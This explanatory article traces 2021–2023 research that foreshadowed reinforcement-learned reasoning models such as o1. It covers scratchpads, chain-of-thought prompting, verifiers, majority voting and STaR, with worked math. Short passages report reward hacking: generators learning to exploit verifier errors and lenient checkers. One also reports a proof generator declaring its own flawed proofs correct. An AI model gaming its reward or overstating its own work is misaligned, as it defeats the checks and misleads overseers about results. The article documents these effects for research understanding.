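# Published research from 2021 to 2023 that foreshadowed reinforcement-learned reasoning models

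## What a reasoning model is

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers a question. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Most of its recognisable ideas had already appeared in open papers over the previous three years. Whether those papers together amounted to a forecast of o1 is harder to settle and depends on exactly what OpenAI had built.

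### The announcement of o1

The main source is OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the research post that accompanied the release of o1. It describes the training method in one sentence: a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively, with little data. The other remarks on training describe its effects. According to OpenAI, o1 learns to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and change approach when the current one fails.

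OpenAI reported large gains over its earlier model, GPT-4o. On the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 attempts. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, GPT-4o had a rating of 808 (the 11th percentile of human competitors) and o1 had a rating of 1,673 (the 89th). On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, o1 outscored the experts with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited for comparison. Human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some natural-language tasks, including writing.

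Most of these numbers are for the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released. The version people could use, o1-preview, scored 44.6% on the AIME. In the product announcement of the same day, OpenAI (2024) reported scores of 83% for the reasoning model and 13% for GPT-4o on an olympiad qualifying exam. Those figures match the results for voting over 64 attempts in the research post's table, but the product announcement doesn't mention the voting.

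Two plots in the research post matter more to the history of the idea than any single score. Both show o1's single-attempt accuracy on the AIME against computation on a logarithmic axis. OpenAI varied the computation used for reinforcement learning in one plot and the computation used for answering, known as test-time compute, in the other. Accuracy rises smoothly in both. Where a curve is close to a straight line, each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying computation by the same factor, so the computation needed grows quickly but predictably. The second plot also showed that a finished model could do better on a question by working on it for longer.

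OpenAI withheld nearly everything needed to reproduce this. It did not name the algorithm, say what earned a reward, or publish compute figures. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a summary of the launch in the style of *The Batch*, lists size, architecture and training among the undisclosed details. The system card, the safety document for the release, describes the training data only in broad categories such as public web data, licensed archives and in-house datasets (OpenAI, 2024). Users could read only a model-written summary of the chains of thought. OpenAI's reasons for this included competitive advantage and the wish to keep an unedited chain that its own staff could monitor for signs of manipulation.

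Models of this kind have since become the norm. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown estimates that their working time has grown from seconds for o1 to days or weeks for the systems of 2026 (Brown, in *RL for LLMs*).

### How a language model learns from reward

Every reasoning model starts from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to make the token that actually came next more probable. To write, the model draws a token according to its probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Neither training nor writing includes a check for whether an answer is true, so a base model given a sum continues with whatever tends to follow such a sum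 in its training text.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses "post-training" to mean all training after that first stage. The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model continues to predict text, but on a smaller collection of questions with good answers. Someone has to supply those answers, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to score what the model writes.

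The vocabulary of reinforcement learning comes from games and robotics, where an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and collects a reward. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. In lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU, 2025), the agent is the language model, the observation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is whether the final answer is correct. The policy is then the model's probabilities for the next token.

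Suppose the question is 29 + 57 and the model writes four solutions. Two of them carry the one and arrive at 86. A third forgets the carry and gives 76, and the fourth slips to 87. A checker compares each final answer with 86 and returns a reward of 1 or 0, the scheme that *ReSyn* (2026) sets out in general form. Many recipes then subtract the average reward of the group, as Thinking Machines, an AI company, does in its tutorial on the subject. The average here is 0.5, so each right solution gets a weight of +0.5 and each wrong one a weight of −0.5. The parameters θ change by

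$$\Delta\theta = \eta \cdot \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid Q)$$

where Q is the question, aᵢ the i-th solution, rᵢ its reward, r̄ the average reward, π the policy and η the size of the step. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes solution aᵢ more probable. Supervised fine-tuning would follow the same direction if a teacher had handed over aᵢ as the model answer. Here the weight decides whether to follow it or go the opposite way. This is a policy-gradient update.

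In a toy model with one parameter z, the chance of writing a correct solution is 1/(1+e⁻ᶻ). At z = 0, the chance is 50%. With a step size of 1, the update above raises z to 0.25 and the chance to about 56%. A training run consists of thousands of such steps over many problems.

The formula weights each solution as a whole, so a pointless line in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the decisive one. If all four solutions are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so this kind of reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already sometimes gets right. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this style of training the dominant one for reasoning models and notes that rewards become especially rare in domains the model has seen little of.

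### Written steps before anyone rewarded them

The idea of letting a model write before it answers goes back at least to 2017, when Wang Ling and colleagues trained a model to solve algebra word problems through intermediate steps in ordinary language. In November 2021 Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, most of them at Google, applied the idea to exact calculation in *Show Your Work*. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so if it must answer at once, it uses no more on a hard question than on an easy one. *Show Your Work* therefore gave the model a "scratchpad", a stretch of text in which it could work. The training example for 29 + 57 spelled out the schoolbook method: 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, so the total is 86.

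Nye and colleagues trained models on sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models with a scratchpad solved the task, while those without one failed even at the largest size tested, one billion parameters. On nine- and ten-digit sums, longer than any in training, the models without a scratchpad failed completely and those with one improved steadily with size. The scratchpad also raised fine-tuned accuracy on evaluating polynomials from 31.8% to 50.7%. When they trained a model with the scratchpad and then retrained it to answer directly, they found no significant benefit. The gain therefore seems to depend on the model writing out the steps when it answers, and not only on the extra information in the training examples.

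Their hardest task was to predict what a Python program would output. Trained on only 374 programming tasks, the scratchpad model solved 5.1% of test tasks, while the model that answered directly solved 10.3%. The researchers then had the model write about 17,000 new programs, ran these through a Python interpreter, and trained on the line-by-line records of their execution. The scratchpad model's score rose to 17.3%, and to 26.6% with further data from other sources. This is an early case of training a model on its own output, but a limited one, because the model wrote only the programs and the worked solutions came from the interpreter.

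Nye and colleagues called it a "clear next step" to drop supervision of the scratchpad and use reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct answers. Their proposal, published almost three years before o1, is close to what o1 appears to be. However, they got one detail backwards, proposing a reward that would shrink as the scratchpad grew, whereas o1 did better when it worked for longer.

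Two months later, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), from a second Google group, showed that large models could write out their reasoning without being fine-tuned to do so. The researchers put eight worked examples before each question, with the steps written in ordinary sentences, and let the model continue. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM scored 17.9% when the examples gave only the answers and 56.9% when they included the steps. The previous best was 55%, from a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a second model to pick among its solutions.

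Wei and colleagues tested whether any extra text would have helped, simply by giving the model more computation. They had LaMDA, another Google model, write a row of dots before its answer. It scored 6.4% with the dots, 6.5% when it answered directly, and 14.3% with real reasoning steps. Putting the reasoning after the answer gave 6.1%. Both the content and the position of the steps therefore mattered, at least for a model not trained to use dots.

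In the same paper, Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's solutions that reached the right answer on GSM8K, and found the reasoning sound in all but one or two. For open-ended arithmetic, a right answer is good evidence of right reasoning, so a reward based only on the answer will seldom reinforce bad reasoning. They warned that this does not carry over to multiple-choice or yes/no questions, where a model can easily reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

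### Five ingredients and a condition

Since OpenAI never published its recipe for o1, any list of the model's components is partly inference. Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter of Cornell made the most careful early attempt in their lecture *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*. They analyzed OpenAI's single sentence on training phrase by phrase and ended with four candidate recipes. *o1 a technical primer*, an Alignment Forum post that builds on their lecture, notes that there are only a few components and so only a few ways to combine them. Five components cover what OpenAI described and what outsiders inferred.

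1. Written reasoning. The model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and the answer is better for them.

2. Training on the model's own samples. The model learns from solutions it wrote itself, where Nye and colleagues had used correct steps from outside. Rush and Ritter quote an OpenAI researcher who recalled that reinforcement learning on the model's own chains did even better than chains written by people.

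3. A reward from checkable answers. A program or an answer key decides whether a solution is right, with no need for a person's opinion of it. OpenAI did not say this of o1. Rush and Ritter inferred it, and the results fit, with the clearest gains in mathematics and code. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives such automatic checking as one reason reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, DeepSeek-R1 among them.

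4. Accuracy that grows with test-time compute. The extra computation can go into one longer chain or into many separate attempts. OpenAI's plot concerns single attempts, so a paper that only samples more solutions has shown a weaker version of the effect.

5. Long chains in which the model corrects itself. The scratchpads of 2021 had no such habit. As *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, they neither check the move from one step to the next nor keep alternatives open.

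A company's word is weaker evidence for self-correction than for any other ingredient of a reasoning model. One commenter on the primer objected that "learns to correct its mistakes" is marketing language that a generous reader could apply to almost any language model. The sample chains that OpenAI published are some evidence against that objection, since they are full of "Wait", "Alternatively" and ideas the model tries and drops, but OpenAI chose which samples to publish. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which OpenAI published in February, gives stronger evidence. For the 2024 informatics olympiad, OpenAI's engineers built an elaborate pipeline to select from 10,000 candidate programs per subtask, written by a specialised version of o1, and the system scored 213 points. The successor model o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems, above the gold-medal threshold,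 with the same limit of 50 submissions and a far simpler selection rule. It wrote slow, simple programs to test its fast ones, a strategy that OpenAI reports nobody designed and that emerged from the reinforcement learning.

All five ingredients depend on scale. Wei and colleagues found that worked examples made small models perform worse. An 8-billion-parameter LaMDA fell from 3.2% to 1.6% on GSM8K, writing fluent but illogical steps. They put the threshold for worked examples to help at around 100 billion parameters, though their own table shows a 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripling its score. A model below the threshold would rarely write a correct solution for a reward to reinforce. The amount of reinforcement learning matters too. On Codeforces, o1-preview reached a rating of 1,258, o1 reached 1,673 with further training, and o3 reached 2,724 with much more computation still. A small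 experiment that failed in 2022 is therefore weak evidence about whether the same idea would have worked in a larger one.

By January 2022, research on scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting had established written reasoning and found the first signs that it depended on scale. Neither technique involved training a model with rewards. The remaining questions are which of the other ingredients were public by the end of 2023 and whether anyone had shown all five working together.

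## Sampling many solutions and picking one: OpenAI's verifiers, 2021

A month before the scratchpad paper, OpenAI published a study that combined several of the five ingredients. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a language model write a hundred solutions to each problem and a second model, the verifier, pick one. The verifier learned from solutions labeled only by whether their final answers were correct. The system did better with more computation per question, up to a point.

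### The case against fine-tuning alone

Cobbe and colleagues wanted math problems that a bright middle-school student could solve but a language model could not. They paid contractors to write 8,500 of them, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing, and named the set GSM8K. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic to solve. Other contractors then solved the problems again, and the researchers fixed or discarded any whose answers disagreed. In a final check of a smaller sample, answers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems. The solutions are written in ordinary sentences, partly because the researchers hoped to learn about the "internal monologues" of language models.

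Their baseline was supervised fine-tuning of GPT-3 on these solutions. Accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of model size. If that trend continued, a model would need about 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the test problems, some 57,000 times the 175 billion in the largest GPT-3. Reaching 80% with more data instead would take at least a hundred times as many training problems. The researchers admitted that the extrapolation was naive, but it gave them a reason to look for a method that improved faster with scale.

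OpenAI's researchers argued that a model that writes one token after another cannot correct its own errors, so one slip in an early line spoils everything after it. This was a fair description of GPT-3 but wrong as a general claim, because o1 also writes one token after another, and reinforcement learning taught it to go back and fix mistakes. Given what the researchers believed in 2021, it made sense to look for a remedy outside the generator, as they did.

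### How the verifier works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a model, the generator, on the training problems for two epochs (two passes through the data).
2. Have the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem, about 750,000 in all.
3. Label each solution correct or incorrect by comparing its final answer with the answer key.
4. Train the verifier for one epoch to predict these labels.
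5. For a new problem, draw 100 solutions from the generator, score each with the verifier, and return the one with the highest score.

The last step is known as best-of-N, here with N = 100. Step 1 stops early because the verifier can only pick a correct solution if the generator writes one. With more training passes, the generator's single best guess kept improving, but its hundred guesses grew more alike, and the share of problems that at least one of them solved fell.

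The simplest verifier would read a whole solution and give it one score. Cobbe and colleagues instead had theirs make a prediction after every token s of the solution to a question Q:

$$V(Q, s_1,\dots,s_t)=P(\text{final answer correct}\mid Q, s_1,\dots,s_t)$$

In training, every token in a solution is labelled 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier learns to minimise the squared error of its predictions, which is smallest when each prediction equals the average label. Suppose a problem asks how many cookies each person gets when 16 people share 8 dozen equally. If 70% of the solutions that begin "8 × 12 = 96" reach the right answer, 6, the best prediction after that line is 0.7. If the line is "8 × 12 = 86", almost no solutions reach 6, and the best prediction is close to 0. The exact same opening rarely recurs, so the verifier has to generalise from similar ones.

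Reinforcement learning has a name for this quantity. The value of a position is the reward an agent can expect from there on, and a value function predicts it. When a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is simply the probability of being right, which makes the verifier a value function for the generator. It can also locate a mistake that nobody has marked. In one solution that the researchers show, the score drops after the text leaves out part of a sum. The simple policy-gradient update cannot do this. (Process reward models, which learn from a judgment of each step, came later.)

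The verifier that scored every token eventually outperformed one that scored only whole solutions. The researchers suspected that scoring throughout a solution encourages a model to judge the reasoning, while a single score at the end lets it memorise answers. With dropout, a standard method for reducing memorisation, the two verifiers performed almost equally well.

### What a hundred samples bought

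With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter one, a gain comparable to making the model 30 times larger. But the computation for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so writing 100 solutions with the small model and scoring them with an equally small verifier takes about seven times as much computation as writing one solution with the large model.

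The largest system solved 55% of the problems. In its announcement, OpenAI compared this with the 60% that a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored on a test from the same dataset.

When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model to give the answer directly, without writing out any steps, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Written reasoning therefore helped even a small model, as long as it had human solutions to learn from. The team also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that the verifier was relying on coarse clues to tell good solutions from bad, and seldom checking the argument.

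### Coverage and choice

The attraction of sampling comes from simple arithmetic. If each sample has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of N is right is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

For p = 10%, the chance that at least one sample is correct is 65% with 10 samples and 99.997% with 100. But about 90 of those 100 samples are wrong, and a random pick is still right only 10% of the time, so any improvement depends on how the solution is chosen.

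Coverage, or pass@k for k samples, is the share of problems with at least one correct sample. The formula applies to one problem at a time, so coverage over a test set has to be measured. A model that averages 10% might solve a tenth of the problems every time and the rest never, in which case more samples would add nothing. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage with up to 10,000 samples per problem. On 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K, coverage for a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best result from voting or a learned reward model rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

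The gap closes when a program can check the solutions. On a set of real software bugs with automatic tests, Brown and colleagues raised another model's score from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250 attempts by keeping any solution that passed. But 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code.

### When more search makes things worse

The 6-billion-parameter system's accuracy rose with the number of samples up to about 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attributed this to wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly scores highly. Suppose that one sample in 500 is a wrong solution that scores above every right one. A batch of 100 contains such a solution 18% of the time, and a batch of 3,200 almost always does. Letting the top few solutions vote on the answer gives some protection, because the others can outvote a single wrong one. Using the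 top three to five solutions worked best with 100 samples, and using about 30 worked best with 3,200.

This is over-optimisation: the score keeps going up while the thing it stands for goes down. Two authors of the verifier paper returned to it a year later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model play the part of human raters, trained smaller models to imitate its judgments, and selected answers with the imitations. The gold score of the selected answers first rose and then fell, along the curve

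$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\log n-\tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of samples and d measures how far the selection moves the output away from what the generator normally writes. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the imitation's errors then reduce it. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still held up to n = 60,000. The peak is at d = α/2β, and because d grows very slowly with n, the top of the curve is nearly flat. If the 2021 verifier followed the same curve, which that study did not test, a peak at 400 samples would mean that 100 samples gave 98% of the possible gain. Cobbe and colleagues chose 100, saying that it captured most of the benefit.

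Training the scorer on more data postpones the decline, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that when reward models learn from pairwise comparisons, the achievable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the gain would require raising that number to roughly the fourth power.

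### Voting without a verifier

In March 2022, Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google showed that much of the benefit was available without a second model. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, they used the same worked examples as the chain-of-thought paper, sampled 40 solutions to each question, and returned the most common final answer. This majority voting assumes that sound solutions agree more often than mistaken ones do. It raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% without any training or labels. Smaller models gained less, with the 20-billion-parameter UL2 rising only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

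That doesn't make voting the better method, because the comparisons with the verifier use different models. Wang and colleagues list the OpenAI systems at 35% with fine-tuning alone and 55% with the verifier (a smaller ratio than the "nearly twice" in OpenAI's announcement). PaLM had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and beat 55% with a single solution per problem. An early GPT-3 model trained on code reached only 23.4% with voting, but it had not been fine-tuned on GSM8K.

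The strongest results from voting came in June 2022 with Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) report in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* that voting over 64 samples raised the largest Minerva from 33.6% to 50.3% on MATH, where the best published result had been 6.9%. On GSM8K, voting over 40 samples raised it from 58.8% to 78.5%. OpenAI had extrapolated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80%, and Minerva came within two points of that score with 540 billion. The extrapolation was for fine-tuned models with one attempt, so Minerva didn't refute it, but the result shows that such a trend line is of little use once the method changes.

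The gains from voting also leveled off early. On MATH, 64 samples gave 97% of the accuracy that voting reached with many more, and on GSM8K 16 samples were enough. OpenAI's Noam Brown later told Stanford students that consensus flatlines before 100 samples. Coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample gets right, kept rising. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva reached 43.4% on MATH with voting, but its coverage with 256 samples was 84.5%. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses. After reading a selection of them, Lewkowycz and colleagues put the true figure above 68%, which is still about 25 points higher than the accuracy of voting.

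Voting accuracy levels off because more samples only give a better estimate of the model's most common answer. If the right answer turns up in 30% of samples and one particular mistake in 40%, ten samples will contain the right answer 97% of the time, but a large enough vote will almost always pick the mistake. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that voting accuracy converges to a limit fixed by the model's own distribution of answers. A verifier can raise the limit by weighting the votes. If it gives right solutions an average score of 0.6 and wrong ones 0.3, the right answer wins with an average of 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18 per sample, against 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.12 for the mistake.

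Recent comparisons support this division between voting and verifiers. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) examines GSM8K problems where a model's 32 samples include both right and wrong answers. When most samples were right, voting chose correctly 99.7% of the time and a learned verifier 92.7%. When right samples were the minority, voting chose correctly only 19.3% of the time, and the verifier did enough better to be slightly more accurate overall, 76.5% to 75.4%. Relying only on the sample the verifier scores highest is still risky. In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026), this method, plain best-of-N, trails weighted voting by more than 10 points on average.

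### A generator that never learned

The verifier paper fully includes written reasoning, one of the five ingredients of a reasoning model, but lacks self-correction. The other three are partly present. Accuracy grew with test-time compute, but only through separate attempts and only up to 400 of them. Noam Brown notes that this kind of parallel sampling uses compute less efficiently than one long chain of thought. The model's own solutions and a training signal from checkable answers were used to train the verifier, but the generator got no further training after two passes over human solutions.

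This was a large omission, because by step 3 the researchers already had all that a policy-gradient update needs: 750,000 of the generator's own solutions, each marked right or wrong. Since correct solutions never made later ones more likely, the system had to generate a hundred samples for every new question. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the verifier paper and majority voting as groundwork that was not strictly reinforcement learning. It credits this early work with three ideas: generating many candidates, evaluating them, and making successful reasoning more probable. The 2021 system had the first two. Wang and colleagues came close to the third when they proposed, as future work, fine-tuning a model on the solutions that won the vote so that it would do as well in a single attempt.

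OpenAI later used a recognisable version of the paper's best-of-N method to get o1's highest AIME score. But o1 scored far higher than GPT-4o even with one attempt per problem, and nothing published about verifiers in 2021 explains that gap.

Rewarding the generator with the verifier's score might well have failed. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall under reinforcement learning as under best-of-n, so a generator in training would also have learned to exploit the verifier's errors. Most later recipes avoid this by rewarding checkable answers directly, though *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows that models still learn to exploit a checker that is too lenient. Checking only the final answer can also miss faulty reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues read Minerva's solutions to MATH problems and found faulty reasoning in 8% of those with right answers, and in 30% at the hardest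 level.

Learned verifiers have since returned in two roles. One is helping to choose among answers at test time. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) points out that popular training methods had dropped the learned value function, which could have served as a verifier. It trains a single model both to solve problems and to judge solutions, which Cobbe and colleagues had thought possible in principle.

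The verifier's other role is to supply a reward where no answer key exists, above all for mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier on proofs that experts had graded, then used its grades as the reward for a proof generator. OpenAI had not used its verifier to train its generator in 2021. To discourage the verifier from reporting false flaws, they trained it with feedback from another model that checked whether the flaws were real. As the generator improved, they spent more computation on verification to label its harder proofs, then trained the verifier on those proofs. They also rewarded the generator for grading its own proofs accurately, because without this training it tended to declare them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

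For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs, checks each one 64 times, and rewrites the best ones using the criticisms. It solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an agent for research mathematics, likewise runs a generator, a verifier and a reviser in a loop. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Aletheia solved six of ten research problems whose human solutions were still unpublished.

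## Training on reasoning that reached the right answer: the Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022

In its verifier paper, OpenAI stopped training the generator after two passes over human solutions. Five months later, in March 2022, a group at Stanford and Google trained a model on its own correct reasoning. In *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a language model answer thousands of questions with written reasoning, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and repeated the process. The loop is older and comes from board games.

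### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called their method expert iteration. It pairs a fast neural network, the apprentice, with a slow tree search, the expert. Given a position in a game, the network proposes a move at once. The search tries out many sequences of moves from the same position, so it usually finds a better move but takes far longer. Training repeats three steps:

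1. Use the search to choose moves in many positions.
2. Train the network to predict the moves that the search chose.
3. Use the improved network to steer the search towards promising moves, which makes the search stronger too.

The search plans moves, and the network generalises the results to positions the search never examined. In the board game Hex, this trained a stronger network than the basic policy-gradient method REINFORCE did, and the final program beat MoHex, a champion Hex program.

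Expert iteration needs only a procedure that produces better solutions than the model's own first attempt. For a language model with an answer key, discarding the solutions with wrong answers does this with very little computation. If a model solves 30% of its problems, the solutions that remain all have correct final answers, though their reasoning may be wrong, and a model trained on them imitates an improved version of itself. Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration as their inspiration and compare this check to the expert's feedback. Their check stays the same throughout training, however, whereas the search that served as the expert in Hex grew stronger along with the network.

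### The STaR loop

STaR starts with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with answers but no worked solutions, and about ten worked examples. Each round has five steps:

1. Put the worked examples in front of each question and have the current model write a rationale (its chain of thought) and then an answer.
2. Keep the rationales that led to the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, mark the right answer in the question and have the model try again. If the new rationale ends in the right answer, keep it but delete the hint, so that the training example looks as if the model had needed no help.
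4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept in steps 2 and 3.
5. Return to step 1 with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy no longer improves.

Zelikman and colleagues call step 3 rationalization. Without it, questions the model cannot answer never enter the training data, and progress ends once the model stops solving new ones. Step 4 returns to the original model because repeatedly training the same copy would overfit it. The only thing that carries over between rounds is therefore the training data each model generates for the next.

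With five problems, the first round might look like this:

| Problem | First attempt | Attempt with hint | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 + 57 | 86, right | not needed | yes |
| 8 dozen cookies shared by 16 people | 6, right | not needed | yes |
| A squirrel ran up to its home; where is the small dog barking? | "tree", right, but for a bad reason | not needed | yes |
| 368 + 475 | 743, forgets a carry | 843, carries correctly | yes, without the hint |
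| A seven-step word problem | wrong | still wrong | no |

The original model then trains on four solutions. In the second round, the new model answers all five questions again, and its solutions replace the old ones. If it now solves the seven-step problem, the third model will train on five solutions. The squirrel question is a real example from the paper. The model reasoned that squirrels are not small dogs and that the answer is therefore "tree". Because "tree" is correct, a check on the answer alone accepts this solution, and the next model trains on it.

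### Filtering as a policy gradient

The loop looks like ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but Zelikman and colleagues showed that it approximates reinforcement learning. Let xᵢ be a question, yᵢ its right answer, r a rationale and ŷ the answer the model gives after it. The indicator 𝟙(ŷ = yᵢ) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Used as a reward, it gives an expected total over the dataset of

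$$J(\theta)=\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{(r,\hat y)\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y=y_i)\big]$$

The expectation is a sum over every possible rationale and answer, each weighted by its probability under the model. Only these probabilities depend on the parameters θ. Since the derivative of a probability p equals p times the derivative of log p,

$$\nabla J=\sum_i\sum_{r,\hat y}\mathbb{1}(\hat y=y_i)\,\nabla p_\theta(r,\hat y\mid x_i)=\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y=y_i)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(r,\hat y\mid x_i)\big]$$

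The term after the indicator is the supervised fine-tuning gradient for this rationale and answer. When the answer is wrong, the indicator multiplies that gradient by zero, so removing wrong solutions from the data doesn't change the total gradient. Fine-tuning on the correct solutions raises the expected number of right answers.

Subtracting the average reward, as many later recipes do, doesn't change the average direction of the update. Probabilities must add up to 1, so making the right solutions more likely already makes the others less likely. In the toy model used earlier for 29 + 57, where two of four solutions are right, the filtered update also raises z from 0 to 0.25. Subtracting the average mainly reduces the noise from estimating the gradient with few samples.

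STaR makes two approximations to this gradient. First, it uses greedy decoding, so the model always takes the most probable next token instead of drawing at random as the formula requires. This reduces noise and requires only one solution per question, but it introduces a bias. A question that the model would get right in 40% of random draws contributes nothing if its single greedy solution is wrong. Second, STaR takes many gradient steps on the same batch of solutions, so most of the training uses solutions from an outdated version of the model. Rationalization departs further from the formula because the model writes those solutions after seeing the answer. Zelikman and colleagues suggest a way to fit it into the same framework but leave the details to future work.

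Even the exact gradient gives little weight to hard questions, as Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, so a small p shrinks the update. In the toy model, the gradient of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a question the model gets right half the time and about 0.01 for one it gets right 1% of the time. Maximising log p instead makes the gradient 1 − p, so the harder question counts for about twice as much as the easier one.

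### What GPT-J learned

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Their best result was on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Method | Accuracy on CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|
| GPT-J, worked examples only | 36.6% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned to answer directly | 60.0% |
| GPT-J, STaR without rationalization | 68.8% |
| GPT-J, STaR with rationalization | 72.5% |
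| GPT-3 (30 times larger), fine-tuned to answer directly | 73.0% |

The STaR scores are the best of each run on the development set, so they are probably a little high. The gain over direct fine-tuning is still large, and STaR achieved it with rationales for only 86.7% of the training questions.

The loop's effect is clearest in addition, where the model had to add numbers of up to five digits using the scratchpad format of Nye and colleagues. With worked examples alone, it solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums. One round with rationalization raised this to 32%. After 16 rounds, the model's overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written steps. Rationalization also allowed the model to learn several lengths of sum at once, whereas without it the model generally did badly on each length until it had mastered the one before.

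On GSM8K, STaR scored 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for direct fine-tuning. Rationalization barely helped on this benchmark, as STaR scored 10.1% without it. After dozens of rounds, the model had produced usable solutions to only 28.7% of the training problems.

The paper omits an important comparison with OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had scored 20.6% after fine-tuning on the human solutions in GSM8K. GPT-3 and the model used in STaR seem to be of similar ability, since GPT-3 scored 5.2% when fine-tuned to answer directly. On this test, then, the model trained on its own solutions scored about half as high as the one trained on human solutions. A reader in 2022 could reasonably have seen STaR as a cheap substitute for human solutions rather than a way to surpass them.

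### Right answers for bad reasons

Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an older and smaller model, failed to improve through this loop even on arithmetic, presumably because it got too few answers right to train on.

Lucky guesses are harder to fix. Suppose a model can work out 40% of the questions and guesses the rest. With five choices, a guess is right a fifth of the time, so the model answers 52% correctly and 23% of the rationales that pass the filter are worthless. That share rises to 43% for yes/no questions and is close to zero for open-ended arithmetic. The paper names yes/no tasks as a weakness and calls filtering out bad reasoning an open problem.

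The quality of the surviving rationales is also hard to judge. Twenty crowdworkers ranked explanations for CommonsenseQA answers. They were 30% more likely to rank STaR's explanations above those GPT-J wrote from worked examples alone, and 74% more likely to prefer STaR's explanations to human ones. Zelikman and colleagues declined to call this human-level reasoning, because many of the human explanations were careless. One appeared word for word more than 400 times in a version of the dataset.

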